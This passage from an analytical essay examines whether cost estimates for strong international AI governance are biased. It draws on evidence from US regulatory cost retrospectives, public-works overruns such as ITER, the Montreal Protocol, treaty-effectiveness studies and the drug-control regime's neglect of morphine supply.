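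The planners of an AI inspectorate could make the same mistake by budgeting for inspectors and equipment but not for lawsuits, staff leaving for better pay at AI companies, or governments delaying visas. Bostrom's $140 for universal surveillance, for example, assumes that equipment and staff costs will fall. Some planners may also deliberately quote a low figure to win approval. A comparison with past projects can correct an honest mistake, but a sponsor who wants a low figure will ignore the comparison unless someone independent makes the estimate.

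People who miss out on benefits because an agency delayed or blocked a model don't know what they lost, so they don't lobby, but the victims of a dangerous model that the agency approved will know whom to blame. Officials therefore have a reason to undercount forgone benefits and to delay approvals too often. The needless delays raise the true cost while the estimate stays low.

Later officials may also use an agency's powers in ways the treaty's drafters didn't intend. Suppose governments create a register of advanced chips to find secret training runs. Tax authorities, police and intelligence services might then ask to use it. Each request could be reasonable, since the register already exists and the extra use costs little, but nobody would have weighed all these uses when the treaty was signed. Drafters can limit what the powers are used for and set expiry dates, but the officials who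 interpret those limits may be the ones who want to exceed them.

A crisis makes all of this worse because it shortens the time for decisions and weakens vetoes. This might make a treaty possible, but the people with vetoes are often the ones who would ask what it costs. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global governance may be possible only when the cost of inaction becomes too great to ignore. It cites nuclear safety rules after Chernobyl and bank regulation after 2008 as examples of governance that followed a disaster. It also warns that past crises have reliably produced some kind of governance but not good governance, and recommends preparing institutions and technical tools beforehand. A treaty drafted in advance could include cost estimates that nobody would have time to make in an emergency.

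### When an organisation works against its own aims

*The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore, 1999) argues against assuming that governments will close an international organisation that no longer serves them. It argues that these organisations gain power of their own because people accept impersonal rules as legitimate and because staff have expertise that governments lack.

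The rules and specialisation that make a bureaucracy effective can also turn it against its mission. Barnett and Finnemore describe five ways this can happen:

- Staff treat procedures as ends in themselves.
- They apply one formula to very different places.
- Exceptions to a rule gradually become normal.
- Staff lose touch with outside information about how well they are doing.
- Departments with different values pursue conflicting policies.

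The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, is their example of exceptions becoming normal. Before 1980, it required that refugees' return home be safe and voluntary, because international law forbids sending them back to danger. According to many observers, the agency then loosened this requirement step by step. Its officials began to weigh refugee protection against other goals, such as peace-building, and involuntary returns became more frequent. Staff who arrived later might not have known that such returns had once been an exception.

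The case illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove it. Barnett and Finnemore knew of no study of how exceptions become normal in international organisations, and they say a bureaucracy's tendency to defeat its own mission is "probabilistic, not deterministic". Governments may also have caused the change. Elsewhere in the article, they describe regional offices at UNHCR that were more willing than its legal department to risk returning refugees, partly to satisfy member states. But whoever was responsible, a forecast of costs based on the agency's original rules would not have included the harm to refugees.

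An AI agency would be vulnerable to the same problems. Its staff might keep counting training computation because chips are easy to count, even after the main danger came from something else. Barnett and Finnemore say vague missions and weak feedback make such problems worse. An agency that exists to prevent catastrophe gets very weak feedback, because a year without a disaster could mean that its rules worked or that they weren't needed. These failures reduce benefits as well as adding costs, so an analyst who corrects only the cost estimate will still be too optimistic about the agency.

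### Why early estimates may be too high

Companies know what compliance would cost them, but regulators usually don't and have to ask. A company that opposes a rule has a reason to give a high figure. A large company may instead give a low figure for an expensive rule it welcomes because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Companies also have little reason to count what their customers lose, so an estimate can exaggerate the cost of audits and still leave out the harm to patients who wait longer for a drug.

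Innovation lowers costs after a rule takes effect. An early estimate usually assumes current methods, but a company that has to pay for audits every year will look for cheaper ways to do them. Software might collect the records that employees first compiled by hand. Better algorithms could also reduce the benefits forgone under a fixed compute threshold by making models trained at the limit more useful. But those models might also become more dangerous, and regulators might respond by lowering the threshold. MIRI's draft treaty would ban some research on algorithms because of this danger, which would also block some of the savings.

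Governments guard their sovereignty when they negotiate, and may remove penalties, limit inspections or insist on a veto. A cost estimate for the original draft will then be too high for the treaty they sign. The estimate of benefits will also be too high, because a regime that can't punish violations prevents fewer of them, so analysts should estimate both for the same version of the treaty. Governments are best able to protect their sovereignty when they sign. If Barnett and Finnemore are right, an agency's expertise may later give it influence that the negotiators didn't intend.

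Opponents of reform can exaggerate too. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), identified three arguments that conservatives have used against reforms since the French Revolution. *Perversity* is the claim that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve, for example because strict AI tests drive users to untested models. *Futility* is the claim that it will change nothing, perhaps because laboratories will train models in secret. *Jeopardy* is the claim that it will endanger something valuable people already have, such as democratic control of government.

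Lerner uses all three arguments, suggesting that efforts to prevent catastrophe might create graver dangers, that states won't cooperate, and that global agencies would threaten liberty. Futility and jeopardy are hard to combine, since an agency too weak to achieve anything is unlikely to threaten liberty. Lerner partly avoids the contradiction by asking what would happen if states did agree. The case of UNHCR also suggests that an organisation can be too weak to resist governments and still harm the people it is supposed to protect.

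Hirschman argued that opponents can make these arguments against almost any reform, so hearing one is weak evidence that it is true. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a cost is real. If opponents would warn about it 90% of the time when it is real and 80% of the time when it isn't, their warning raises that chance only to about 53%. Evidence for a specific mechanism should count for much more. Hirschman also criticised reformers' own stock arguments, including the claim that failing to act will bring disaster. Advocates of strong AI governance often make this claim, and their warnings need the same scrutiny.

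### Predictions for the five kinds of cost

The table applies these mechanisms to estimates that a regime's sponsors publish before it takes effect. "Too low" means that a careful later study would find a higher cost. Data on past rules can test some of the predictions, especially those about compliance, but predictions about forgone benefits and lock-in are much harder to check.

The costs of power and lock-in could be both overstated and understated, because the losses are probably very uneven. If 19 out of 20 agencies remain weak and one becomes almost impossible to remove, an estimate that assumes moderate harm would be too high for the 19 and far too low for the one. A study of typical cases would then conclude that the critics exaggerate, even if the one bad case did more harm than all the others combined.

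| Kind of cost | Prediction for early estimates | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Running and compliance | Too high for companies' compliance, too low for the agency's own budget | Companies supply the figures and later find cheaper methods; planners of the agency are optimistic and its tasks grow |
| Forgone benefits | Too low | People don't know which benefits they lost, and officials get more blame for accidents than for delays |
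| Harm from enforcement | Too low if the penalties survive negotiation | Drafters expect penalties to deter and rarely plan for their use; later officials may use them more widely |
| Shifted risk | Too low | Drafters concentrate on the activity they regulate and overlook what people do instead |
| Concentrated power and lock-in | Too high in most cases, far too low in a few | Governments usually keep vetoes, but a crisis can remove them and later officials can extend an agency's powers |

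## Statistical studies of past rules, projects and treaties

Researchers can check some of these predictions by comparing a rule's actual cost with what officials expected. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where federal agencies must publish an economic analysis before issuing any rule they expect to cost more than $100 million a year.

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared forecast and actual costs for 28 rules, most of them on pollution or safety at work. Agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3. An earlier version, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), has a fuller breakdown for 25 rules. They counted a forecast as accurate if the actual cost fell within the forecast's stated margin of error or within 25% of the forecast.

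The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal rules for the White House, made a similar comparison in *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005). The report covered 47 rules issued between 1975 and 1996, including rules on car safety, appliances and nuclear plants, and added a third measure, the ratio of benefits to costs. If the forecast ratio was too high, the rule was worse value than its sponsors promised.

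| Forecast | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Not determined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues: reduction in pollution or other harm | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| OMB: benefits | 18 | 19 | 2 | 8 |
| Costs | 12 | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Ratio of benefits to costs | 11 | 22 | 14 | 0 |

Harrington and colleagues found that costs were overestimated far more often than underestimated. OMB found 16 overestimates and 12 underestimates, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither sample shows agencies habitually understating the costs of their own rules, which they would do if the critics were right.

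The benefit forecasts look worse, and overstated benefits weaken the case for a rule just as understated costs do. OMB's officials found 19 overestimates and 2 underestimates. If both errors were equally likely, a split this lopsided would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand samples. The record may be even worse, because 12 of the 18 "accurate" benefit forecasts were pesticide bans, which OMB counted as accurate by definition. Without them, 6 forecasts were accurate and 19 were too high.

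The evidence on value for money is weaker than the table suggests. OMB lacked a benefit or cost figure for 15 of the rules and assumed that the missing forecast was accurate. Without those rules, 15 ratios were too high, 9 too low and 8 accurate. OMB described the 47 rules as a convenience sample. In *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (2006), Harrington judged the exercise only slightly less problematic than another study that he called "deeply problematic".

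Some of the classifications also depend on judgement. In 1986 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned dinoseb, a pesticide that peanut farmers used, and forecast losses of about $70 million in the first year. It then let farmers in several southern states use another chemical, paraquat, which saved them around $400,000 a year. Harrington and colleagues therefore classified the forecast as an overestimate. OMB classified it as an underestimate, partly because nobody had measured how much of the crop farmers lost by switching to a cheaper and less effective chemical.

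Later reviews haven't settled the matter. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that generally opposes regulation, summarised reviews by the research group Resources for the Future. In those reviews, regulators had overestimated benefits by 25% or more for 10 of 22 rules or requirements, estimated them about right for 6 and underestimated them for 6. This is a much weaker tendency to overestimate benefits than OMB found. The EPA's own look-back, EPA (2014), had too little data on what companies had spent, and the agency's staff struggled to separate spending that the rules had caused from spending that would have happened anyway.

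### Why the cost forecasts missed

Total cost is the amount of pollution removed multiplied by the cost of removing each unit, so a forecast can be wrong because of an error in either number. In the 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited workers' exposure to fumes from the ovens that make coke for steel. Its consultant predicted that three steel companies would spend about $91 million. They spent $5 million to $7 million, largely because they didn't fully comply, so workers got less protection than OSHA had promised. For EPA and OSHA rules, forecasts of the cost per unit were too high six times and too low six times.

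In other cases, companies really did spend less than forecast. OSHA's technical consultant expected a 1974 limit on vinyl chloride, a gas that causes cancer, to cost $1 billion. Companies spent about a quarter of that, partly because a new process for making plastic resin reached the market within a year of the rule. Harrington and colleagues point out that delay may partly explain such savings. Regulators may postpone a rule after an industry protests that it would be ruinous, which gives engineers time to find a cheaper method. If the rule had taken effect immediately, the original forecast might have been about right. Governments that adopted an AI treaty during an emergency would not give companies that extra time.

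American procedures also push cost forecasts upwards. Many laws require agencies to show that a technology capable of meeting the standard exists, so the agencies price that technology even though companies may choose something cheaper. Companies complain when a forecast is too low but have no reason to complain when it is too high, so agencies correct the low errors and leave the high ones. Treaty forecasts may not be corrected in this one-sided way, because diplomats often negotiate in private.

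Flexible rules most consistently cost less than forecast. Eight of the 25 rules used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, and agencies overestimated the cost of seven of them. A company that can choose where and how to cut pollution will find the cheapest option. An AI rule that required evidence of safety but left the method to developers might cost less than forecast for the same reason. A cap on training computation would give developers much less choice of method.

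Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, looked for the sources of error in 28 studies of 13 large EPA rules. For 10 of the rules, companies complied in ways that the EPA hadn't expected. The agency had misjudged the baseline for eight rules and had made too little allowance for new technology in six. It predicted large savings from a rule requiring more ethanol because it expected petrol to cost almost twice as much per gallon as ethanol by 2022, but the two prices stayed close together.

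Forecasting AI without a treaty is much harder than forecasting fuel prices. EPA analysts were studying a familiar industry and knew roughly how many refineries there were. An analyst in 2026 would have to predict which companies will train frontier models ten years later, which algorithms they will use, and what harm the models will do. Since the baseline was wrong for 8 of 13 EPA rules, a single baseline for AI deserves very little trust.

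### Costs that neither estimate includes

Studies that compare an agency's cost forecast with later costs usually leave out any kind of cost that the forecast omitted, because they have to compare the same kinds of cost. An omitted cost can therefore be very large without making the forecast look wrong.

In Harrington and colleagues' account of normal practice, agencies always count capital equipment and running expenses. They sometimes count legal expenses, waiting time and harm to workers, and rarely count the government's own monitoring and enforcement. They leave out disrupted production, distracted managers, discouraged investment and innovation that never happened. Most of these missing items are forgone benefits, where critics of AI governance expect the largest losses.

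The economists cite two attempts to estimate such losses from the outside. In models of the whole US economy, the long-run cost of environmental regulation exceeded companies' direct spending by 30% to 50%, but nobody has tested the models against real outcomes. Other researchers estimated how much a company's total costs rise when it reports an extra dollar of spending on pollution control. One study of the steel industry produced figures of up to $12, while a study of 11 industries found 80 cents, which would mean that companies recover part of the money through savings elsewhere. The range is so wide that an analyst can choose a multiplier to support almost any conclusion.

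Agencies leave the cost of government monitoring out of their estimates because it is small compared with what industry spends. Estimates for strong AI governance would need to include it, because inspection is the main activity and might involve searching for secret data centres in uncooperative countries.

The comparisons also take one rule at a time. People who think that regulation costs more than governments admit usually point to whole programmes, most often Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up toxic waste. Congress had a few large sites in mind, but Superfund grew into one of the biggest programmes in American environmental policy. A study of a single rule can't detect that growth. Harrington and colleagues avoided the question because they found it hard even to state in a testable form.

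### When governments build the thing themselves

When a government is the builder, cost forecasts tend to be too low rather than too high. Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, studied 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth about $90 billion. Planners had underestimated the cost of almost nine in ten. Projects cost 28% more than planned on average, with overruns of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. The errors hadn't shrunk in 70 years. The researchers argued that honest forecasters would have learned from their errors, and concluded that planners were misrepresenting costs to get projects approved.

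The same researchers later found that benefits also fell short, with new railways carrying on average about half the passengers that planners had forecast.

Harrington and colleagues were puzzled by the contrast with regulation, since new technology should cut the cost of a railway as readily as the cost of a filter. Part of the explanation is that the agency commissioning a railway and the contractor building it both gain from a low estimate, because they want the project to go ahead. A company facing a regulation wants to stop it and will check the cost estimate. The economists mention Robert Moses, who built much of modern New York and, according to one biographer, deliberately underestimated the cost of his projects, then asked for more money once construction had begun.

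Projects can also run over budget when the estimates are honest. Suppose two designs would each cost $100 million, and engineers honestly estimate one at $80 million and the other at $120 million. The planner picks the first and overspends by 25%. Each estimate was as likely to be high as low, but choosing the lowest one favors designs whose costs were underestimated. A government choosing among several designs for an AI inspectorate would face the same problem. Not all estimates are too low, though. One older study of federal water projects found a tendency to overestimate construction costs.

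The ITER fusion reactor in southern France is an example of a project that governments run jointly. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement in 2006. They expected to spend about €5 billion on construction and to switch the machine on in 2016. In 2024 the project's managers proposed starting research operations in 2034, and by then cost estimates had passed €20 billion.

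Joint governance probably accounts for some of that. The members pay largely in components made by their own industries, because each wants its companies to learn the technology. Engineers must therefore fit together parts from several countries, and a late delivery by one member holds up the rest. Changing the plan requires agreement among governments that disagree about much else. But ITER is also the first machine of its kind and size. The National Ignition Facility, a laser-fusion laboratory that the United States built alone, cost roughly three times its original estimate. One case isn't enough to separate the effects of cooperation from those of novelty, and an AI inspectorate would face the difficulties of both.

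Budget overruns may still have only a modest effect on the total cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that governments budget $500 million a year for an AI agency and end up spending $2 billion, an error similar in proportion to ITER's. If the agency also delays AI products worth $200 billion a year by three months, the delay costs $50 billion, and a 10% error in that estimate is larger than the whole overspend.

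Together, the two bodies of evidence support the earlier table's forecast that estimates of compliance costs would tend to be too high and estimates of an agency's own budget too low, though the evidence on compliance costs is mixed. The past record can't be used to check the estimate for the largest item.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is the favorite example of advocates of strong treaties. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans and were destroying the ozone layer. Later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out, and the ozone layer is recovering. The treaty is binding and restricts trade in the chemicals with countries that stay outside it, although governments report their own figures.

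Whether the Montreal Protocol cost far less than anyone feared, as many people remember, depends on which forecast one checks. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published one in May 1986, 16 months before governments signed the treaty, and the EPA published another in August 1988, 11 months after. The economist James Hammitt compared both with the price that American companies later paid for CFCs. Because the government limited supply by issuing permits, that price shows how much buyers would pay to avoid giving up one more kilogram, which is the cost of the last kilogram cut.

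RAND had been too pessimistic overall. When the price reached $6 to $8 a kilogram, use of two of the main CFCs was already 40% to 60% below the forecast baseline. Carmakers had switched their air conditioners to HFC-134a, which no company knew how to produce commercially in 1986. RAND's forecast for a third chemical, used as a solvent, was accurate. The EPA's 1988 forecast, made after two years of frantic research by industry, included low-cost and high-cost scenarios. The high-cost scenario was about right for cuts of around half, while the low-cost scenario was too low.

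Harrington and colleagues gave priority to the 1986 forecast, which they recorded as an overestimate, because it had more influence on the American decision to sign. OMB dated the CFC rule to 1988 and recorded its forecast as accurate. Both entries are defensible, so the same treaty can easily be cited as evidence of exaggerated costs or of good forecasting.

The price of CFCs also does not measure the effects on people with asthma. Most inhalers used CFCs to propel the drug, and the treaty allowed governments to exempt essential medical uses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ended the exemption for albuterol, the standard reliever, at the end of 2008. The old inhalers were cheap generics, while the replacements used a different propellant under new patents and had no generic version on sale.

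Anupam Jena and colleagues (2015, *JAMA Internal Medicine*) followed about 109,000 adults and 37,000 children with asthma and private insurance. Their average out-of-pocket payment per albuterol prescription rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25.00 just after the ban on CFC inhalers, then fell to $21.00 by the end of 2010. For every $10 increase, the share of adults using the drug fell by 0.92 percentage points and the share of children by 0.54. The $11.40 rise would therefore have stopped about one adult in a hundred from using it. The researchers found no significant change in hospital admissions or emergency visits.

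That is a small effect on an insured population. The study doesn't cover people without insurance, who paid the full price. The cost arose 20 years after the treaty, from the combination of patent law, a chemical ban and a national drug regulator's decision. An analyst in 1986 would have had to trace the treaty's effects through to drug prices to find it. By the time the FDA set the date, its officials could easily foresee higher prices.

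The treaty also shifted risk. HFC-134a doesn't harm ozone, but over a century it traps more than a thousand times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Governments agreed in 2016, at Kigali in Rwanda, to cut HFCs too. CFCs trap even more heat than HFC-134a, so the switch still slowed global warming. That benefit played little part in the original case for the treaty, but it was probably much larger than the unforeseen harm to patients.

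The Montreal Protocol resembles a frontier AI treaty in one important way, since a small number of companies made the product. But CFCs had substitutes, because buyers wanted cold food and clean circuit boards, which other chemicals could also provide. If a frontier model's danger comes from the same general capability that customers pay for, it has no harmless substitute. The costs of a halt would then be unlikely to fall the way the costs of abandoning CFCs did.

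### What treaties achieve

The Montreal Protocol is also unusual because it worked. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) pooled the statistical evidence on treaties in every field. Over ten years, the team searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations, according to the study leader's account for Democracy Without Borders. The meta-analysis combined the results of the 82 higher-quality studies.

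To combine studies of such different things, meta-analysts must put the results on a common scale. One study might find that a treaty raised trade by 8%, and another that a treaty improved a country's score for torture by 0.1 on a five-point index. Meta-analysts usually divide each effect by the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how much countries normally vary. If the standard deviations are 40% and one point, the effects become 0.2 and 0.1, and they can average them.

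The conversion makes comparison possible but ignores how much each outcome matters. An effect of 0.1 on the risk of nuclear war would matter more than an effect of 0.5 on the paperwork for wine exports. A treaty that fails by a statistician's standard could still pass a cost-benefit test if it slightly reduced an enormous harm, which is what supporters of AI treaties claim.

Hoffman and colleagues found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects that governments intended. They found no such consistency for treaties on the environment, human rights, security and several other subjects. The treaties that worked seemed to do so more through socialisation, with governments absorbing new norms from one another, than through slow legal processes.

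Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only feature of treaty design that appeared to help. Poirier and Hoffman recommend it on that basis in their summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. On its face, this favours strong AI governance over voluntary governance.

Hoffman and colleagues, however, conclude only that enforcement has the *potential* to improve results. "Enforcement" is also a broad term. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the protocol for a similar review, counts legal penalties, fines and "naming and shaming" as forms of enforcement. Publicly criticizing a government that hides a training run is very different from cutting off its chips, so evidence about the average effect of the two is weak evidence about either.

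Weak enforcement lowers both the costs and the benefits of a treaty, but not necessarily by the same amount. The invented regime from the first section costs 50 units in delay and saves an expected 50. If a third of laboratories evade it, the delay costs about 33. If those laboratories are also the ones taking the most risks, the saving might fall to 20. The regime would then cost less but also save less per unit of cost, much like OSHA's rule on coke ovens.

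### Which states join

States choose their treaties, which complicates all of this evidence. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) wrote *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* in response to scholars who had noticed that states nearly always obey their treaties and rarely punish one another. Those scholars inferred that penalties matter little and that helping governments comply works better.

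Downs and his colleagues offered another explanation for high compliance. They defined the *depth* of a treaty as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. If a treaty caps a country's emissions at 100 when the country was going to emit 95, the country will comply fully and the treaty will change nothing. Under a deep treaty, each state would gain by cheating while the others comply, and the larger the gain, the stronger the penalty needed to deter it. High compliance without penalties may show only that governments have mostly signed shallow treaties.

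A company that already tests its models could keep all its promises under the White House accord on AI, but that would be little evidence that it would obey an order to stop training.

Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested the idea on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. The political scientist Beth Simmons had found that countries which made this promise were less likely to impose restrictions afterwards. Von Stein built a statistical model of the decision to accept, including influences that no dataset records, such as a government's private commitment to open markets. Once she allowed for these influences, the promise itself had little effect, and the treaty had mostly screened for governments that were already going to leave payments unrestricted.

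Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same year. They paired each country that had signed with a similar one that hadn't and still found that the commitment constrained governments. Their method can match countries only on measured characteristics, and von Stein's relies on assumptions about unmeasured ones. The two sides disagree about which weakness is worse, and data on a single treaty article can't settle that.

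Selection can also make treaties look worse than they are. Governments often negotiate about a problem because it is getting worse, so the countries that join a treaty may have been likely to do badly even without it. A simple comparison with countries outside the treaty would then make it look as if the treaty caused the trouble. The better studies in a meta-analysis try to correct for both kinds of selection, but their methods have the same difficulties as those used in the Article VIII debate.

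The selection problem also affects estimates of cost, and here the direction of the bias is clearer. States that voluntarily join a demanding treaty tend to be those that can meet it at low cost, so the costs observed among members will be lower than those reluctant states would bear if made to join. If 40 countries without a frontier laboratory adopted strict limits and reported almost no cost, their reports could be accurate but would be no guide to what the limits would cost the United States or China.

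### Power and reversibility

None of the studies measures whether a rule concentrated power. The list of regulatory costs that Harrington and colleagues adapted has no entry for it. The closest topic Fraas and colleagues cover is market power. They report evidence that American rules requiring special petrol in certain cities raised wholesale prices most where few refiners competed, and that railways charged isolated power stations more for the cleaner coal that an acid-rain programme encouraged the stations to buy. Economists could detect these companies' gains in power from prices, but prices would not reveal an official's power to refuse permission for a training run.

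Treaty evaluations have a similar gap for a different reason. Hoffman and colleagues asked whether treaties produced their intended effects, and entrenching a secretariat is not one of them. A treaty that achieved its stated aim would count as a success even if it also left governments unable to remove the secretariat's leaders.

Lock-in is even harder to find in these samples, because the rules came from a country where other institutions could undo them. The EPA let some farmers return to aldicarb, a pesticide it had banned, when the alternatives failed to protect their potatoes. Congress stopped the EPA from requiring centralised testing of car exhausts, and OSHA dropped its limit on cotton dust outside the textile industry after deciding that the risk there was insignificant. An international agency that controlled advanced chips might face no court or legislature that could undo its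 rules.

Even a perfect sample of this size could miss a rare disaster. Suppose a review of all 47 OMB rules found no case of lock-in. If each rule had a 6% chance of lock-in, the review would still find none about 5% of the time (0.94⁴⁷ ≈ 0.05). The data therefore could not rule out a 6% risk, which would be intolerable for an institution meant to govern AI everywhere. The calculation also assumes that a worldwide AI agency would be as easy to reverse as a rule on cotton dust.

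## Case histories: international control of drugs and of money laundering

Statistical studies of rules and treaties leave out the costs that nobody measured. A case history can recover some of them, because a historian can follow one regime for decades and look for damage that its founders never estimated. Like strong AI governance, the international regimes for drugs and money laundering control things that have both good and bad uses. The drug treaties cover morphine, which relieves the pain of dying patients but can also cause addiction. The rules against money laundering make banks look for criminals among customers who are nearly all honest.

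### How the drug treaties work

Governments began to control drugs jointly after a conference in Shanghai in 1909. They later merged most of their agreements into the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (1961), which took effect in 1964. By 2008, 186 countries had joined. Members must restrict opium, morphine, heroin, cocaine, cannabis and many synthetic drugs to medical and scientific use.

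A company needs a government licence to make or trade these drugs, and every shipment abroad needs an import certificate from the buyer's government and an export permit from the seller's. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a panel of 13 experts based in Vienna, supervises the trade. Each year every government tells the board how much of each drug its patients and researchers will need, and that estimate limits the country's supply. If a country estimates 20 kilograms of morphine, other countries may not sell it 30. Governments also report what they made, traded and used, and the board's staff compare the figures to find drugs that have gone missing. If a government sends no estimate, the board sets one for it.

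The board can ask a government to explain a discrepancy, publicise the failure and, as a last resort, recommend that other countries stop trading drugs with the offender. It almost never makes that recommendation. Judged by the four features of strength, the regime has very wide scope and full legal force, but its verification consists mostly of checking paperwork.

The system does prevent leaks. In March 2026 the board's representative told the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs, where governments set drug policy, that the estimates were a "success story" because so little of the legal supply is diverted (CND Blog, 2026). The representative also apologised that the board could not print one of its reports because it was short of cash. The board is cheap to run, so its budget is almost no guide to what the regime costs.

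### Patients without morphine

The most serious medical cost of the Single Convention was foreseen in its preamble, which recognises that narcotic drugs are "indispensable for the relief of pain and suffering" and that governments must make adequate provision for them. In the terms used for AI proposals, this was an unweighted cost, because it was named in the text and then neglected.

The best-known measurement came 56 years later from a commission of doctors and economists convened by the medical journal *The Lancet*. Knaul, Farmer and colleagues (2017), in *Alleviating the access abyss in palliative care and pain relief*, estimated that more than 61 million people a year experience serious suffering from illness or injury that palliative care could ease. Over 80% of them live in low- and middle-income countries, where such care is scarce or absent. Between 2010 and 2013, the world distributed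 298.5 tonnes of opioid painkillers a year, in morphine equivalent, and low-income countries received 0.1 tonnes of that.

| | Opioids distributed per patient in need of palliative care (mg of morphine equivalent a year) | Estimated share of need met |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 68,194 | 3,090% |
| United States | 55,704 | 3,150% |
| Western Europe | 18,316 | 870% |
| China | 314 | 16% |
| India | 43 | 4% |
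| Haiti | 5.3 | 0.8% |
| Nigeria | 0.8 | 0.2% |

A country with a share above 100% distributes more opioids than its palliative patients need, partly because doctors also prescribe them after surgery and for chronic pain.

Knaul and colleagues calculated that the missing drugs would cost about $145 million a year if every country paid the lowest retail prices found in rich countries, and about four times as much at the prices countries actually reported. They compared this with the $100 billion a year that governments spend on enforcing drug prohibition. The comparison is a little unfair, because patients also need nurses, training and secure storage. A basic palliative care package that includes staff and equipment would cost low-income countries about $2.16 per person a year, far more than the drugs alone. Knaul and colleagues say the extra investment would equal a high proportion of what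 those countries spend on health.

### How much of the shortage the convention caused

The convention can't be the whole explanation, because Canada and Nigeria are both parties to it. Knaul and colleagues list several causes, including doctors' exaggerated fear of opioids, health statistics that count years of life but not pain, and a preoccupation with preventing misuse. Low profits on generic morphine also matter, since companies earn more from patented opioids (Rosa, Knaul and colleagues, 2025, *Towards opioid access without excess*). In a World Health Organization (WHO) survey covering 105 member states, more than a third of respondents reported barriers arising from legislation, and respondents also named unreliable supply and poor financing, according to PAHO's *People with medical needs are "left behind in pain" reveals new report*.

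The convention still made the shortage more likely, because its drafters attached procedures to the aim of keeping drugs from traffickers but not to the aim of supplying patients. A government has to explain itself to the board if it lets morphine leak to traffickers. Letting cancer patients go without morphine breaks the government's promise just as clearly, but the board's strongest penalty is to recommend a trade embargo, which would make the shortage worse.

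The estimates can also perpetuate low use. Suppose a health ministry bases next year's estimate on last year's consumption. If few doctors prescribed morphine last year, the ministry will request little, hospitals will run out, and few doctors will learn to prescribe it. Governments can raise an estimate during the year, but only if an official notices the need and does the paperwork. In its annual report for 2025, INCB (2026) said that a lack of raw material was not the cause of the gap and suggested that governments' estimates may contribute.

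Patients could hardly correct this themselves. Knaul and colleagues observe that people who die in pain within a few months don't form effective pressure groups. Stolen morphine, by contrast, leads to arrests and headlines. Theory predicts this pattern for forgone benefits. The pattern also suggests that a strict AI regime would do its least visible damage in countries whose ministries have few staff to apply for licences.

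The shortage may also expose patients to other risks. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) reports that tramadol, tapentadol and codeine make up 87.7% of opioid use in poorer countries, where strong opioids such as morphine are scarce. Many of those countries don't control tramadol, whose widespread use has its own risks. Patients who can't get a legal painkiller may look for an illegal one.

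### How long recognition took

By the mid-1990s, more than 30 years after the convention, the board was reporting shortages of medical opiates. The World Health Assembly, in which the WHO's member states vote, did not formally recognise palliative care as a responsibility of health systems until 2014. Two years later the board admitted in *Availability of internationally controlled drugs* (INCB, 2016) that the promise of adequate supply had "not been completely fulfilled". This understated the shortages, since Haiti had less than 1% of the opiates its patients needed.

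Supply has improved since then. Between 2015 and 2024, the amount of controlled opioids available per person for medical use rose by 263% in low-income and middle-income countries, but it is still less than 6% of the level in rich countries, according to *Opioids for Medical Use*, a page published by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. The board estimates that reaching minimally adequate levels in every region would take at least 43,000 kilograms of morphine a year, while poorer countries use 4,750 kilograms for palliative care, according to *INCB recommends increased morphine production for palliative care* (2025), published by the International Drug Policy Consortium, a network of groups that campaign for drug policy reform.

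A strict regime didn't prevent excess either. In the United States, doctors began prescribing opioids for many more kinds of chronic pain in the 1990s, and an epidemic of overdoses followed, which heroin and illicit fentanyl later made worse. A presenter from the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp (2026) wrote in June that "we have failed on both sides of the mandate", since most people who need palliative care don't receive it and fewer than 10% of people with drug-use disorders get treatment.

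### The drug office's own list

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) published an unusually frank account of the regime's side effects. In UNODC's *Making drug control 'fit for purpose'* (2008), its executive director, Antonio Maria Costa, named five unintended consequences:

- a huge criminal black market
- *policy displacement*, in which police and prisons took money that public health needed
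- *geographical displacement*, in which growers and traffickers moved to another country when one government cracked down
- *substance displacement*, in which users and suppliers switched to drugs that were harder to control
- the stigma and exclusion of people with addictions, many of whom couldn't get treatment

The list omits the lack of pain relief. Costa instead named "a well functioning system" for supplying medical drugs among the regime's achievements. By then the preamble was 47 years old, and the board in the same city had been writing about shortages for over a decade. Even a candid institution can miss a cost if none of its staff are assigned to measure it.

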